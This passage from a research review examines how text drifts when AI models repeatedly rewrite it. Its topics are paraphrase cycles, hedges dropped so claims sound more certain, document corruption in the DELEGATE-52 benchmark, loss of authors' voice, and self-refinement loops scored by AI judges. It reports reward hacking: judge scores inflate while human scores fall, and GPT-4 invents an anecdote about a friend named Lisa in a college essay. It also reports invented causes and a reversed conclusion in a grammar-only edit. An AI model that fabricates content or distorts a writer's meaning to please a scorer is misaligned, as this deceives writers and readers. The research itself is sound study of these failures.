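The wording itself can settle too. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had eight models paraphrase 1,000 English sentences for 15 rounds, along with smaller sets of paragraphs and Chinese sentences. They expected the sentences to wander through the vast number of possible paraphrases. Instead, each version tended to resemble the one from two rounds earlier. To quantify this, they used the edit distance *d*, the number of single-character changes that turn one text into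 another, scaled to run from 0 to 1. If a chain has *n* versions and *x*ₖ is the *k*th of them, the score is

$$\tau=1-\frac{1}{n-2}\sum_{k=1}^{n-2}d(x_k,x_{k+2})$$

A chain that alternates perfectly between two versions scores 1. On the English sentences, Llama3-70B scored 0.60, GPT-4o 0.81 and Qwen2.5-7B 0.86.

The two-step cycle likely arises because paraphrasing requires the model to change the wording, and once it has turned version A into B, one of the easiest different wordings is A again. When the team asked for a version unlike both of the previous two, the chains repeated every three steps. Changing prompts or models between rounds didn't break the two-step cycle, nor did replacing 5 percent of the text with synonyms. The cycle also appeared when the team asked GPT-4o-mini to polish a paragraph (0.86) or clarify it (0.83), which is closer to what people ask of an AI editor.

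A chain of rewrites that has settled may still have drifted from the original text. One sentence in the study described the filibuster, the US Senate's delaying tactic, as stopping 51 senators from "steamrolling the opposition". By rounds 7 to 9, GPT-4o-mini was alternating between "dominating the minority" and "overpowering the minority", and had lost the original's slangy contempt. Anyone comparing each version only with the previous one would have seen steady editing, although the text was just switching between the same two phrases. Wang and colleagues found that models with stronger cycles preserved meaning better, but they measured meaning by embedding similarity, which detects this kind of change poorly.

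Their chains also involved some selection. In each round the model produced ten candidates, and the one it gave the highest probability went forward, so the model's own probability was a kind of score. Choosing among the candidates at random, as a control run for a click loop would, weakened the cycles with little loss of meaning.

In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) had four models rephrase the opening sentences of 450 documents for 50 rounds. With greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most likely next token, the output usually settled into a fixed sentence or a short cycle of sentences within a few rounds. With ordinary random sampling, the models kept producing new sentences for much longer. In one greedy example, Llama-3.1-8B changed "We begin with a prologue" to "The story commences with a prologue" in the first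 round, then alternated between that sentence and "The narrative begins with a prologue", without ever restoring the "we".

### From "may" to "is"

A hedge can disappear from a sentence that otherwise keeps all its facts and its tone, as happened in round 1 of the insole ad. Belem and colleagues studied this change on its own. If *c* is the certainty a text expresses, on a scale from 0 to 1, a rewrite changes it by

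$$\delta=c(\text{rewrite})-c(\text{source})$$

Certainty distortion is the share of rewrites for which δ isn't zero. It has an upward part, for rewrites that sound more certain than the source, and a downward part, for rewrites that sound less certain.

Scoring each text separately worked poorly, so the team had GPT-5.4-mini compare the two texts side by side without telling it which was the original. The model judged every pair in both orders, and if it gave opposite answers, the pair counted as a tie. To validate these judgments, the team collected ratings of 240 pairs from 129 people, after excluding nine others for inattention and similar problems. Agreement among the raters was low, at about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model's rank correlation with the consensus was 0.47, compared with 0.34 for the average person.

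A correlation of 0.47 leaves room for many mistakes on individual pairs. But random mistakes should fall about equally in both directions, so they would tend to hide a shift toward certainty rather than create one. The direction of the distortion is therefore better established than how often it occurs.

The source texts were 397 scientific findings and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports, half of which the team chose because they contained a marker of uncertainty such as "suggests". When five models paraphrased the scientific findings, between 37.5 and 64 percent of the rewrites changed how certain the claim was. For the radiology sentences, the range was 24 to 38 percent. In one radiology rewrite, Qwen3-8B presented a lung disease as the cause, though the radiologist had listed it as a possible explanation.

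Most of the models made sentences more certain 1.5 to 2 times as often as they made them less certain. On scientific findings, GPT-5.4-nano and Llama 3.3 70B were roughly balanced, and on radiology sentences Llama weakened certainty more often than it strengthened it. Part of any tendency to strengthen is expected, because a tentative sentence has more room to become firmer than a firm one does. But that doesn't explain why four of the five models, all except GPT-5.4-nano, strengthened 50 to 75 percent of the least certain scientific findings and weakened only 20 to 50 percent of the most certain ones.

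Ghafouri and Ferrara's results appear to contradict this, because texts of differing certainty converged on moderate confidence in their chains. Both results can hold if repeated rewriting moves texts toward a level of certainty somewhat above the middle of the scale. Tentative texts would then become firmer and very confident ones milder, and certainty would rise more than it falls when the sources contain many hedges. This doesn't fully explain the results, because Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite made about a fifth of the already confident scientific findings even more confident.

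### Five rounds of paraphrasing

Belem and colleagues then had each model paraphrase its own output for up to five rounds and compared every version with the original. For scientific findings, nearly all the distortion happened in round 1. For radiology sentences, the share that sounded more certain than the original kept growing. With Claude Haiku 4.5, it rose from 20 percent after one round to 40 percent after five. The share that sounded less certain stayed roughly flat for every model.

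Doubling in five rounds is substantial, but it is slower than simple compounding. If each round independently inflated 20 percent of the sentences not yet affected, and no sentence ever went back, the share after five rounds would be

$$1-0.8^5\approx 67\%$$

Going from 20 to 40 percent in four further rounds requires only about 7 percent of the unaffected sentences to change per round.

Two things could explain the gap. Some sentences may have regained a hedge in a later round, and the sentences were probably not all equally likely to become firmer. If only the half that the team chose for their markers of uncertainty could become firmer, a first-round rate of 20 percent overall would mean 40 percent within that half, and five independent rounds would make 0.5 × (1 − 0.6⁵), or 46 percent, of all sentences firmer. That assumption is too strict, since a sentence without a marker can also become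 firmer, but the result is much closer to the observed figure.

The two kinds of text may also have behaved differently because the radiology sentences had more hedges to lose in later rounds, with 4.84 markers of uncertainty per 100 words compared with 1.54 in the scientific findings. The team suggests this as a possible contributor but has not established that it is a cause. By this reasoning, the insole ad would behave like a scientific finding because it has only one hedge to lose. The rates count the sentences that became more certain but don't measure how much more certain each one became. A sentence that went from "could be" to "probably is" in round 1 and to "is" in round 4 counts once, so the drift within affected sentences may have continued after the rates levelled off.

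### Bigger models, human reporters and better prompts

Telling the models to rewrite a finding as if for *The New York Times* raised the distortion rate from 48 to 75 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 60 to 75 percent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Both models often imitated science journalism and wrote that researchers had "discovered" something. Since there was no score to improve, having any aim can increase drift. A loop experiment therefore needs a control with a random target.

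Larger models did better in some families and tasks but not in others. The table gives the percentage of single rewrites that sounded more certain than the source and the percentage that sounded less certain. The total distortion is the sum of the two.

| Model | News: more certain | News: less certain | Radiology: more certain | Radiology: less certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 23.2 | 21.1 | 20.8 | 5.0 |
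| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.1 | 24.4 | 9.8 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1 | 31.0 | 16.2 | 2.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.6 | 25.2 | 19.9 | 9.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.1 | 26.7 | 11.4 | 15.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7 | 24.0 | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 48.6 | 26.7 | 14.8 | 9.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9 | 19.6 | 15.5 | 3.1 |

When rewriting news, the full GPT-5.4 changed the certainty of claims in 46 percent of rewrites, about as often as the smallest GPT-5.4 model (44 percent), but it weakened claims roughly twice as often as it strengthened them. A bias toward certainty is common, but an operator can't assume that a given model has it.

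Journalists also change the certainty of what they report. The scientific findings came with sentences that news stories had used to report them, and the same judge found changed certainty in 23.9 percent of those sentences, compared with 44 to 75 percent for the five original models. Belem and colleagues warn that this isn't a controlled comparison. The reporters had more context and different editorial aims, and they weren't asked to rewrite one isolated sentence. The difference still suggests that the models weren't simply reproducing the average habits of science journalism. It is unknown whether people would also inflate certainty over several rounds of the same task.

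Asking the models to be careful helped only partly. The team added three instructions one after another: keep the meaning, add nothing unsupported, and don't change the certainty. With all three, the average distortion fell from 50.6 to 40.1 percent for paraphrases and from 64.3 to 41.9 percent for news. The first two instructions reduced inflation and deflation about equally. The third made the two nearly equally common, but about two in five rewrites still had one or the other.

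An editing loop could undo even that gain. If a fifth of the candidates overstate the seed's claims and a fifth understate them, the rewrites may have no bias on average, but a click test that favours firm claims can still select the overstated ones. The prompts were also tested only on single rewrites. In translation chains, Mohamed and colleagues found that stricter prompts preserved more of the facts over many rounds but did not stop the loss.

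### Whether less randomness helps

Operators can turn down a setting called temperature, which controls how often the model picks something other than its most likely next word. Evidence is mixed on whether this reduces drift. When Mohamed and colleagues had Llama translate 30 news items into French and back, factual accuracy fell during the first two rounds and then held steady at a temperature near zero, but kept falling at a temperature of 1. Belem and colleagues found the reverse for how certain claims sounded. Greedy decoding, which amounts to a temperature of zero, increased distortion by 9 to 20 percent across their models, and most of the extra changes made claims sound more certain.

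The two teams measured different kinds of error, which probably accounts for much of the conflict. In the selection model, lowering the temperature shrinks the random part of each rewrite but leaves the bias. If a model gives "keep your feet warm" a probability of 60 percent and "may help keep your feet warm" 40 percent, sampling drops the hedge in 60 percent of rewrites, and greedy decoding drops it every time. A low temperature therefore protects against random errors, such as a lorry turning into a bus, but makes the model's most likely distortion nearly certain.

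The number of rounds also matters. If the hedge never returns, five rounds of sampling at those odds remove it in 99 percent of chains, so sampling loses nearly all its advantage over greedy decoding. The certainty comparison used single rewrites, while the translation test ran for many rounds, and nobody seems to have measured both kinds of error in the same chain. Tone is a further complication, because Perez and colleagues found that a higher temperature strengthened the pull toward the attractors when Llama3-8B was paraphrasing. An operator running a click loop has limited choice anyway, since a model at zero temperature produces the same rewrite each time, leaving no variants to test.

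### Damage to working documents

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* introduced DELEGATE-52, a test that uses longer documents than the short texts discussed so far. It has 310 sets of real documents and editing tasks, covering 52 kinds of professional document, including accounting ledgers, recipes, subtitles and crystallography files. In most runs, the model received documents of a few thousand tokens, along with other files on the same topic that the tasks didn't require, as might happen in an office.

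Scoring a long series of edits is hard because there is usually no correct final version to compare against. The researchers avoided this problem by making every task reversible. For example, a model might split a ledger into separate files by type of expense, and a fresh session would then merge the files back into one ledger in date order. A perfect editor would restore the original exactly. Ten such round trips make 20 interactions.

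A separate program for each kind of document then compares the result with the original. For recipes, the program extracts the ingredients, steps and tips, which count for 40, 40 and 20 percent of the score. Changing 200 grams of butter to 800 lowers the score considerably, but changing it to 0.2 kilograms has no effect. Generic similarity measures were a poor substitute for these programs. Even GPT-5.4's ratings as a judge accounted for no more than a quarter of the variation in the programs' scores.

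The table shows how the three best of the 19 models lost about a quarter of the content. The last column shows what their final result would have been if every round trip had destroyed the same proportion of content as the first.

| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 | After 20 at the initial rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 72 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 55 |
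| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 56 |

As with the radiology sentences, damage accumulated more slowly than simple compounding would predict, but in a longer test of four models, none levelled off. GPT-5.4 lost 27 points in the first 20 interactions, falling to 72.9, and another 14 in the next 80, falling to 58.7.

The averages change smoothly, but about 80 percent of the total damage came from single round trips that lost at least ten points. The round trips in between often left the documents almost intact. By the end of 20 interactions, 55 percent of GPT-5.4's runs had at least one loss that large. An operator who found one document intact would therefore have learned little about whether the next would be.

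An advertisement would probably lose less than a quarter of its content. GPT-5.4 kept 91 percent of the content in documents of about 1,000 tokens but only 60 percent in documents ten times as long, and an ad is far shorter than either. Splitting and merging files also causes more errors than local changes to wording, so the result applies better to a long product page or report that an AI keeps reorganising. The scoring programs don't measure tone, so a document could score 100 even if it no longer sounded like its author.

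Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, a response by the paper's researchers, describes the benchmark as a stress test, not a measure of how useful the models are. It adds that average losses for Python code were under 1 percent and that commercial systems can limit the damage by checking each step. In the paper's experiments, giving models basic tools for editing files and running code made the results slightly worse, but the researchers say this setup doesn't represent a well-engineered product.

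Newer models probably do better. GPT-4o kept only 14.7 percent of the content after 20 interactions, while a version of GPT-5.4 released 16 months later kept 71.5 percent. No results on repeated rewriting seem to have been published for the leading models released since then. Tests of single edits give some evidence that very capable models can still rewrite far more than a task requires. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) asked models to fix bugs in code and measured how much else they changed. GPT-5.5 at its high reasoning setting fixed 82 percent of the bugs at the first attempt, but its unnecessary changes were more than four times as large as those of Claude Opus 4.7.

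### When drift compounds and when it levels off

Assuming a constant *b* overestimates later drift in most of these experiments, because the early rounds do more damage than the later ones. This can happen even if the model behaves identically in every round. Suppose an article has ten details, five with a 40 percent chance of disappearing in each round and five with a 2 percent chance. On average, the article loses 2.1 details in round 1, 3.0 over the next four rounds and 0.8 over the five after that. The loss slows because most of the fragile details disappear in the early rounds.

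If *b* starts at −0.1 and shrinks by a fifth each round, the total after ten rounds is −0.45 instead of −1.0. This pattern fits the library article and the radiology sentences reasonably well. If drift slows this way, a test of one rewrite can overstate the rate of drift and understate the total.

Drift stops altogether only when the chain reaches wording that the model doesn't change or keeps returning to. Short texts, tight instructions and low randomness make this more likely. In Geng and colleagues' chains, longer starting sentences usually produced more distinct versions. Whole paragraphs rarely repeated word for word within 50 rounds, although individual sentences in them did. A headline may therefore settle within a few rounds, while an essay may still be changing after dozens.

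Drift keeps compounding when each round can introduce errors that later rounds don't repair. A text can lose only the details it has, but there is no limit to the false details that rewriting can add. Once the lorry had become a bus, later translations could not restore it, and the next one could turn the bus into a car. The multi-language chains leveled off only after about 95 percent of their claims had stopped matching the source.

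A loop that selects for clicks may also keep a draft from settling as it would without a score. Each winning version can add something new, such as the claim that the insoles keep feet dry "all winter", which the next rewrite can exaggerate. An experimenter should therefore compare the scored loop with the unscored control after each round, not only at the end. A large change in round 1 is weak evidence that clicks caused it, since paraphrasing alone often changes the text as much. If the control has settled by round 5 and the scored version is still changing in round 10, the clicks are a much more likely cause.

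## AI edits compared with human edits

Running the loop without a score shows how much a model changes a text on its own. But people also change drafts when they revise them, so AI edits should be compared with human ones. Few studies do this directly, and none of those below optimized text for clicks or sales.

### Writing an essay with AI available

Abdulhai, White and colleagues began *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* with an experiment in which 100 native English speakers in the United States each wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness. The team gave 55 of them, chosen at random, access to GPT-4o-mini to use however they liked. Of these, 28 generated less than 40 percent of their text with it, and the team counted the other 27 as heavy users.

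An AI judge then sorted the essays into for, against and neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9 percent higher among heavy users than among people who wrote without AI. This increase is relative, so if 30 in 100 unaided essays were neutral, about 51 in 100 heavy users' essays would be. Heavy users also rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice than people who wrote without AI did, but were about as satisfied with them. Light users answered similarly to the group without AI.

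Random assignment determined who had access to the model, but not who relied on it. People without a firm opinion may have been more willing to let the model write, and their essays might have been neutral anyway. The published transcripts fit both this explanation and the possibility that the model made the essays more neutral. One heavy user asked for an introduction and supplied a thesis that was already balanced, that money meets basic needs but can't bring true happiness. Another asked the model the essay question and got an answer that covered both sides. The experiment also can't measure drift, because nobody started from a seed draft.

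### The same drafts, revised by students and by AI

The second part of the study starts from drafts of opinion pieces about self-driving cars, which 86 university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. An expert commented on each draft, and the student revised it. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Claude Haiku model to compare the models' revisions with the students'.

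The AI revisions changed far more of the wording than the students' own revisions did. When asked for a general revision, the models cut pronouns by 40 to 60 percent and added 57 to 90 percent more adjectives. They also used more emotional words, both positive and negative. The students typically changed each of these by less than 5 percent.

AI revisions moved essays further than human revisions did, and mostly in one direction. The team found this by plotting the essays' embeddings in two dimensions with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. An arrow runs from each draft to its revision, and the arrows for AI revisions end in a region that contains no human essays.

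A two-dimensional plot can exaggerate how parallel the arrows are. If the analysis includes the AI revisions, the difference between AI and human prose may itself be one of the two directions it picks out. A ratio calculated from the full embeddings would avoid this problem:

$$A=\frac{\left\lVert\sum_i \delta_i\right\rVert}{\sum_i \lVert\delta_i\rVert}$$

Here δᵢ is the change in the embedding of essay *i*. *A* is 1 if every essay moves in the same direction, and about 0.11 if 86 essays move equally far in unrelated directions. All three models also made the same kinds of changes to pronouns, adjectives and emotional words, which supports the common direction seen in the plots.

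### Why AI edits move in a common direction

Newer models also change style in similar ways to one another. In *Voice Under Revision*, Van Nuenen (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite 300 personal stories and tracked 13 markers of style. Each marker moved in the same direction for all three models. For example, contractions fell by 31 percent, and the share of stories containing a dash rose from 26 to 72 percent. The pattern was almost the same whether the prompt asked the model to "improve" the story or just to "rewrite" it. Asking the model to preserve the author's voice made the average change 32 percent smaller, but most markers still moved in the same direction.

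Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that the cause is training on human feedback. Developers reward models for answers that people like, so a model that knows little about the individual writer may learn to produce whatever convinces most readers. This could explain the increase in both emotional and analytical language, and they compare the result to clickbait. Their explanation is a conjecture, since they didn't compare models before and after such training. If they are right, some of the apparent drift from rewriting comes from selection during training. A control without a click signal would still include that drift, so comparing the loop with the control would underestimate the total effect of optimization, including training, on the text.

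### When the request was only for grammar

The study's most worrying claim is that AI can change an essay's meaning even when asked only to correct its grammar. In at least one such edit, a Claude model reversed a student's reason. The student had written that the benefits of self-driving cars didn't outweigh the drawbacks, so "perhaps America is not ready" for them. The edit said that the drawbacks didn't outweigh the benefits. It also dropped "perhaps", the kind of hedge that models often remove when rewriting. The paper gives examples to support its claim, but no count of how many conclusions changed.

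The average shifts from grammar edits were small unless the model also received the expert's comments. In one set of embeddings, the shift rose from 0.012 to 0.033 for Gemini and from 0.013 to 0.042 for GPT-5-mini when the comments were included. Many of the comments concerned claims, evidence and reasoning, so they conflicted with the request for grammar corrections. Some of the extra shift may come from following the expert's advice.

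The "minimal edits" condition has a similar problem. Its prompt, given in the appendix, was "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count", which limits the length but not the number of changes. The large shifts in that condition are therefore weak evidence of what an AI does when asked to edit lightly.

### Whether a shift in embeddings means a change in meaning

Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from similar measurements. Van Nuenen used one of the same embedding models as Abdulhai and colleagues. He found an average cosine similarity of 0.84 to 0.90 between a story and its rewrite, compared with 0.22 for random pairs of texts, and concluded that the rewrites had kept the meaning. Abdulhai and colleagues treated shifts in that model's embeddings as evidence that meaning had changed.

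Embedding similarity alone can't show whether an edit changed the meaning. Even a reversed instruction can score high, and a change in style can lower the score. In van Nuenen's stories, however, the amount of stylistic change, measured with 13 markers, had a correlation of only −0.26 with similarity, which accounts for about 7 percent of the variation. Most of the variation came from something other than those markers, possibly changes in content.

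One student's draft opened with a crash that injured friends of a roommate, weighed the arguments about self-driving cars, and ended by saying the writer was wary of them and wouldn't buy one. When revising, the student kept most of the original sentences but added a thesis, that society should not popularise these cars, and a new argument about lost jobs. GPT-5-mini's grammar edit reworded many sentences but kept the draft's position. In its general revision, the writer instead supported "continued development and careful integration" of the technology. That revision also blamed the crash partly on impaired judgment and a lapse of attention, which the draft had not done.

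The student's revision changed the argument more than the grammar edit did, but the student chose that change, so it isn't drift. The invented cause of a real accident does count as drift, even if it barely changes the text's embedding. The students' revisions show how much people tend to change, but an AI revision can differ from the student's and still be faithful.

### Which traits of the writer fade

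A rewrite can keep every claim and still sound less like its author. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrite texts by people whose traits were known from records or questionnaires. The 12 prompts included requests to polish a text, rephrase it or improve its clarity. The team trained classifiers to predict the traits from the original texts, then ran the classifiers on the rewrites.

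The table shows the classifiers' F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and combine how often a classifier's predictions are right with how many of the true cases it finds. The last column divides the drop in score by the original score's margin over random guessing.

| Trait | Original text | AI rewrite | Random guessing | Share of the margin lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 0.351 | 0.260 | 0.244 | 85% |
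| Moral values | 0.640 | 0.578 | 0.521 | 52% |
| Empathy | 0.657 | 0.603 | 0.541 | 47% |
| Political affiliation | 0.664 | 0.591 | 0.490 | 42% |
| Personality | 0.658 | 0.602 | 0.514 | 39% |
| Gender | 0.694 | 0.623 | 0.495 | 36% |

On the rewritten texts, the classifiers tended to classify authors as older, less empathetic, and more likely to be male and Democratic than they were. Some of the loss in accuracy may have occurred because the classifiers had not been trained on AI prose. But rewriting also weakened some links between wording and traits. For example, it narrowed the difference between men and women in their use of negative emotion words.

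The texts also became more alike in complexity, with the variance falling by 21 to 50 percent in the main results. Exceptions included Llama's grammar corrections of computer science abstracts, where the variance rose, though possibly by chance.

Sourati and colleagues concluded that the core meaning survived, partly because 87 percent of the embedding similarities were above 0.95. Four team members also rated the similarity of 20 pairs of texts, giving an average of 2.97 out of 3. That sample is too small to rule out occasional serious errors. If 1 rewrite in 20 had a serious error, a sample of 20 would contain none about 36 percent of the time.

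Neither this study nor van Nuenen's had human editors rewrite the same texts. A professional copy editor might also make a writer sound older or more formal, so these results show that AI editing removes personal traits, but not that it removes more than a human editor would.

### Ten batches of edits

Gooding, Lopez-Rivilla and Grefenstette (2025), in *Writing as a testbed for open ended agents*, tested something closer to an editing loop. They had Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o revise documents such as essays, memos and guides in ten successive batches of five edits. The model read the current version before proposing each batch. After each batch, human raters compared the document with the original for clarity, consistency, accuracy and relevance. They also checked whether the model had made each edit as intended.

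Claude carried out its edits most accurately, but its documents received the lowest ratings. It also added far more text than the other models. Across the models, ratings tended to be lower with larger insertions and higher with larger deletions, while the amount of added text had no detectable relationship with accuracy. GPT-4o added little text, and its documents improved steadily.

Gooding and colleagues asked expert human editors for suggestions on five of the documents. The editors often proposed removing, replacing or rewriting material, whereas the models mostly proposed additions.

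These ratings suggest that selection can sometimes reduce drift. If readers dislike padding, a loop that keeps the best-rated version would discard some of the material a model adds on its own. In the selection model, *r* would be positive for that kind of change. But readers who prefer shorter text could also favour a version that cuts a necessary warning.

The experiment didn't test this, because it kept every batch whatever its rating. The raters also judged quality, not faithfulness to what the author meant. The team deliberately chose edits unlike the earlier ones, which may have produced more unusual additions than ordinary use would.

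### What writers approve

Someone who asks for an edit wants the text to change. A calmer version of an angry letter may express the writer's considered view better than the draft did. A writer who has read the other side's arguments may want a more moderate essay.

Some evidence suggests that AI edits can help writers express what they mean. In the main experiment by Röttger and colleagues, writers preferred the AI's paragraph to their own in 63 percent of cases, and in just over half of those they said it reflected their opinion better. They rated the idea of AI making their writing clearer at an average of 81 on a scale from 0 to 100. AI also helped most when writers had undersold themselves. Those whose paragraphs had sounded unusually unconfident gained about 18 points in perceived confidence, while those who already sounded very confident gained fewer than 3.

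But the AI made these writers seem 4.5 points more extreme to readers, an effect that most writers said they didn't want. This appears to conflict with the neutral essays about money, probably because Röttger and colleagues gave the models each writer's stated position, which the models then argued more forcefully, whereas some people writing about money gave the model an open question. The distortions were smaller when the model had a full draft. Averaged over 20 measures, they were about 5 points when it was asked to rewrite the draft and 6 when asked to improve it, compared with 10.5 when it had only a numerical rating of the writer's view.

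The 63 percent approval rate is also weaker evidence than it seems, because writers edited the AI's paragraphs only 23 percent of the time, mostly in minor ways, even though they were told to edit until the text reflected their opinion. Warnings about specific distortions didn't reliably make them edit more often. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) reports that researchers also made fewer edits to AI-generated abstracts than to human-written ones, although those with doctorates edited the AI versions more. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), people revising AI drafts to match their own style seldom removed words typical of AI writing.

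Some writers accept text because they see nothing wrong with it. One participant in *Reactive Writers* said the suggestions "didn't contradict what I was going to say". In an editing loop, small changes accepted by a standard this low can add up. However, writers may become more selective over time. Gooding and colleagues cite an earlier revision system whose users accepted most suggestions at first but fewer in later rounds.

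Röttger and colleagues also tried to reduce the distortion. Instructing the model to preserve the writer's position didn't reliably help. They then trained reward models on readers' ratings and used them to choose versions that distorted the writer's position less. This reduced the distortion, but writers accepted fewer of the chosen versions. A loop that optimized for the author's approval could therefore select for distortions she had said she didn't want.

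## Rewriting to please an AI judge or classifier

Some editing loops replace clicks with ratings from an AI judge that follows a marking guide, or from a classifier, a model trained to sort texts into categories. Researchers have run human drafts through complete loops like these and asked people what they thought of the results.

### Self-refinement

The simplest such loop needs only one model. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes Self-Refine, which Madaan and colleagues introduced in 2023, as a single model improving its output by repeatedly writing feedback and revisions, with no change to its weights.

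Later tests gave mixed results. In *FinLFQA* (2025), a study of answers to financial questions, refinement using only the model's own feedback made results worse for every model tested. *Refine-n-Judge* (2025) describes chains in which every revision replaced the previous one, whether or not it was better. The answers grew wordier, and the ninth version beat the sixth only 40 percent of the time. Results improved when a judge had to approve each revision before it replaced the previous one.

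In basic self-refinement, the model therefore aims for a high score but doesn't discard revisions that score lower, so a bad revision becomes the starting point for the next. Both studies used model-written answers, so they provide little evidence about what happens to a person's draft.

### Five rounds on a college essay

In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) started with 23 personal essays that people had written for college applications, collected in 2019. One copy of a model, the judge, scored each essay from 1 to 10 on conventions (grammar and punctuation), depth, details and style, gave an overall score, and suggested improvements. Another copy rewrote the essay in response. This loop ran for five rounds, with GPT-3.5 in both roles in one set of runs and GPT-4 in the other.

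The team then hired 23 people with humanities backgrounds to mark the essays using the same guide as the model, so different instructions can't explain a gap between the human and model scores. Three people marked each essay, and nobody saw two versions from the same chain.

People and the GPT-3.5 judge gave the seed drafts similar scores. The judge scored the rewrites much higher than people did, and in the last round the human scores fell while the judge's stayed high. Conventions, which covers punctuation, was the only item on which both sets of scores kept rising. On the other items, human scores either stopped improving after one round or fell in the last few rounds.

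The gap was smaller with GPT-4. Human scores lagged behind the judge's in the middle rounds but were rising again by the end.

Both models are old, and nobody seems to have published a direct replication with current ones. The experiment also has no control in which the model rewrote the essays without a judge, so it can't separate drift caused by aiming for a score from drift caused by rewriting. People marked the essays for quality, not faithfulness to what the student had written.

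### What the writer and the judge both saw

Each copy of the model was also given either one or three earlier rounds of the exchange. Pan and colleagues varied this number separately for the writer and the judge, which gave four settings and 92 chains per model. With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores clearly diverged from the human ones when both copies got the same number of rounds, and the gap was wider with three rounds than with one. When the two copies got different numbers of rounds, the gap was not statistically significant.

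The team suggests that two copies of a model with the same history come to misread the marking guide in the same way. But each setting had only 23 essays, so a difference that isn't statistically significant could still be real.

Pan and colleagues also had a fresh copy of GPT-3.5 score each essay without seeing the conversation, and this offline judge's scores stayed close to the human ones. If the essays had exploited a weakness in how GPT-3.5 scores writing, the fresh copy should have overrated them too. The inflation more likely came from the conversation, where the judge could see its own advice next to a revision that followed it, and may have given credit for following it. This can't be the whole explanation, because a judge that saw three rounds while the writer saw one also had its own advice in view.

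Whatever the cause, an operator can easily check for inflated scores by scoring every version with a copy of the judge that doesn't have the earlier rounds in its context. This catches only inflation that comes from the conversation, since Liu and colleagues found that some text can get inflated scores from an independent judge too.

### A friend called Lisa

In one of the GPT-4 chains that Pan and colleagues published, the text drifts in a way that a fresh judge would also miss. The seed draft is a short piece of general advice about thinking happy thoughts, with no personal story. The scores below are averages of the judge's five marks, which in this chain include one for originality.

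| Version | What GPT-4 added | Average mark |
|---|---|---|
| Seed draft | | 6.4 |
| Round 1 | Happiness as an elusive butterfly, happy thoughts as tinted glasses | 8.0 |
| Round 2 | A lonely semester at college and a quotation from Seneca | 9.2 |
| Round 3 | A best friend, Lisa, a successful lawyer who explains her secret | 10.0 |
| Round 4 | More ornate wording | 9.8 |
| Round 5 | Still more ornate wording, including a symphony played on the mind's strings | 9.8 |

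The judge's feedback had called for personal anecdotes. GPT-4 had no information about the student's life, so it could only make them up, and the marks rose each time it did. Neither a fresh judge nor a human marker could have detected that Lisa was invented without seeing the seed draft. In a college application, this would be a serious deception, and the student might not realize how serious if the essay looked better.

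The instructions made invention more likely. They required the judge to suggest improvements even to a good essay and the writer to make real changes, so neither could declare the essay finished.

A single chain can't show how often this happens. The changes in the GPT-3.5 chain were milder. A student had ended a story about leading a choral speaking team with a throwaway line, "Oh, and did I mention that we got into the top 3?" By round 4 that line was gone, and the essay ended with several sentences about empathy and leadership philosophy. The marks in this chain were also noisy. In round 3, GPT-3.5 returned the essay unchanged, yet the mark for details fell from 9 to 7.

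### Feedback adds less than expected

*Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (Alexander, 2026) is the closest work with current models. Seven models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, each wrote a data analysis and a paper about it. A grader model marked the work on 26 items, and the writer model revised it twice. Every model worked with every grader, including itself. The average score rose from 59 to 76 percent over the three rounds. The models did not start from a human draft, so the study can't measure drift from one, but it includes a control that the essay experiment lacked.

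In the control, the writers had the same time and tools for two revisions but received no marks or comments. When the other six models graded the final versions, work revised with feedback averaged 73 percent and work revised without it averaged 65. Much of that difference came from Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model. Excluding Haiku, the averages were 78 and 74. Opus 5.5, one of the strongest writers, gained almost nothing from feedback, averaging 94 with it and 93 without.

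About half of the score changes between rounds were no larger than the differences a grader produced when it marked the same submission repeatedly, so chance would often decide which version won, as with small click tests. Graders also missed serious problems. Alexander planted seven faults, one at a time, in a submission that had scored well, and only one, the use of simulated data, lowered the score much.

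The results are similar for human drafts. In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 rewrite 120 papers submitted to a machine learning conference to impress AI reviewers without changing the science. On a scale that runs to 10, second rewrites guided by a review scored an average of 0.04 points lower than second rewrites that repeated the first instruction. A third unguided round added little. The first instruction already told the models to make the paper more assertive, so the comparison doesn't show what rewriting without an aim would do.

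Feedback also has a limited effect when one model reviews and edits over more rounds. *Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026) ran 984 human-written papers through ten rounds with Qwen3.6-35B as both reviewer and editor. It tested three sets of instructions, one of which encouraged the editor to fabricate better results. In specific scenarios, the method raised the overall score, but for only 36 percent of the papers.

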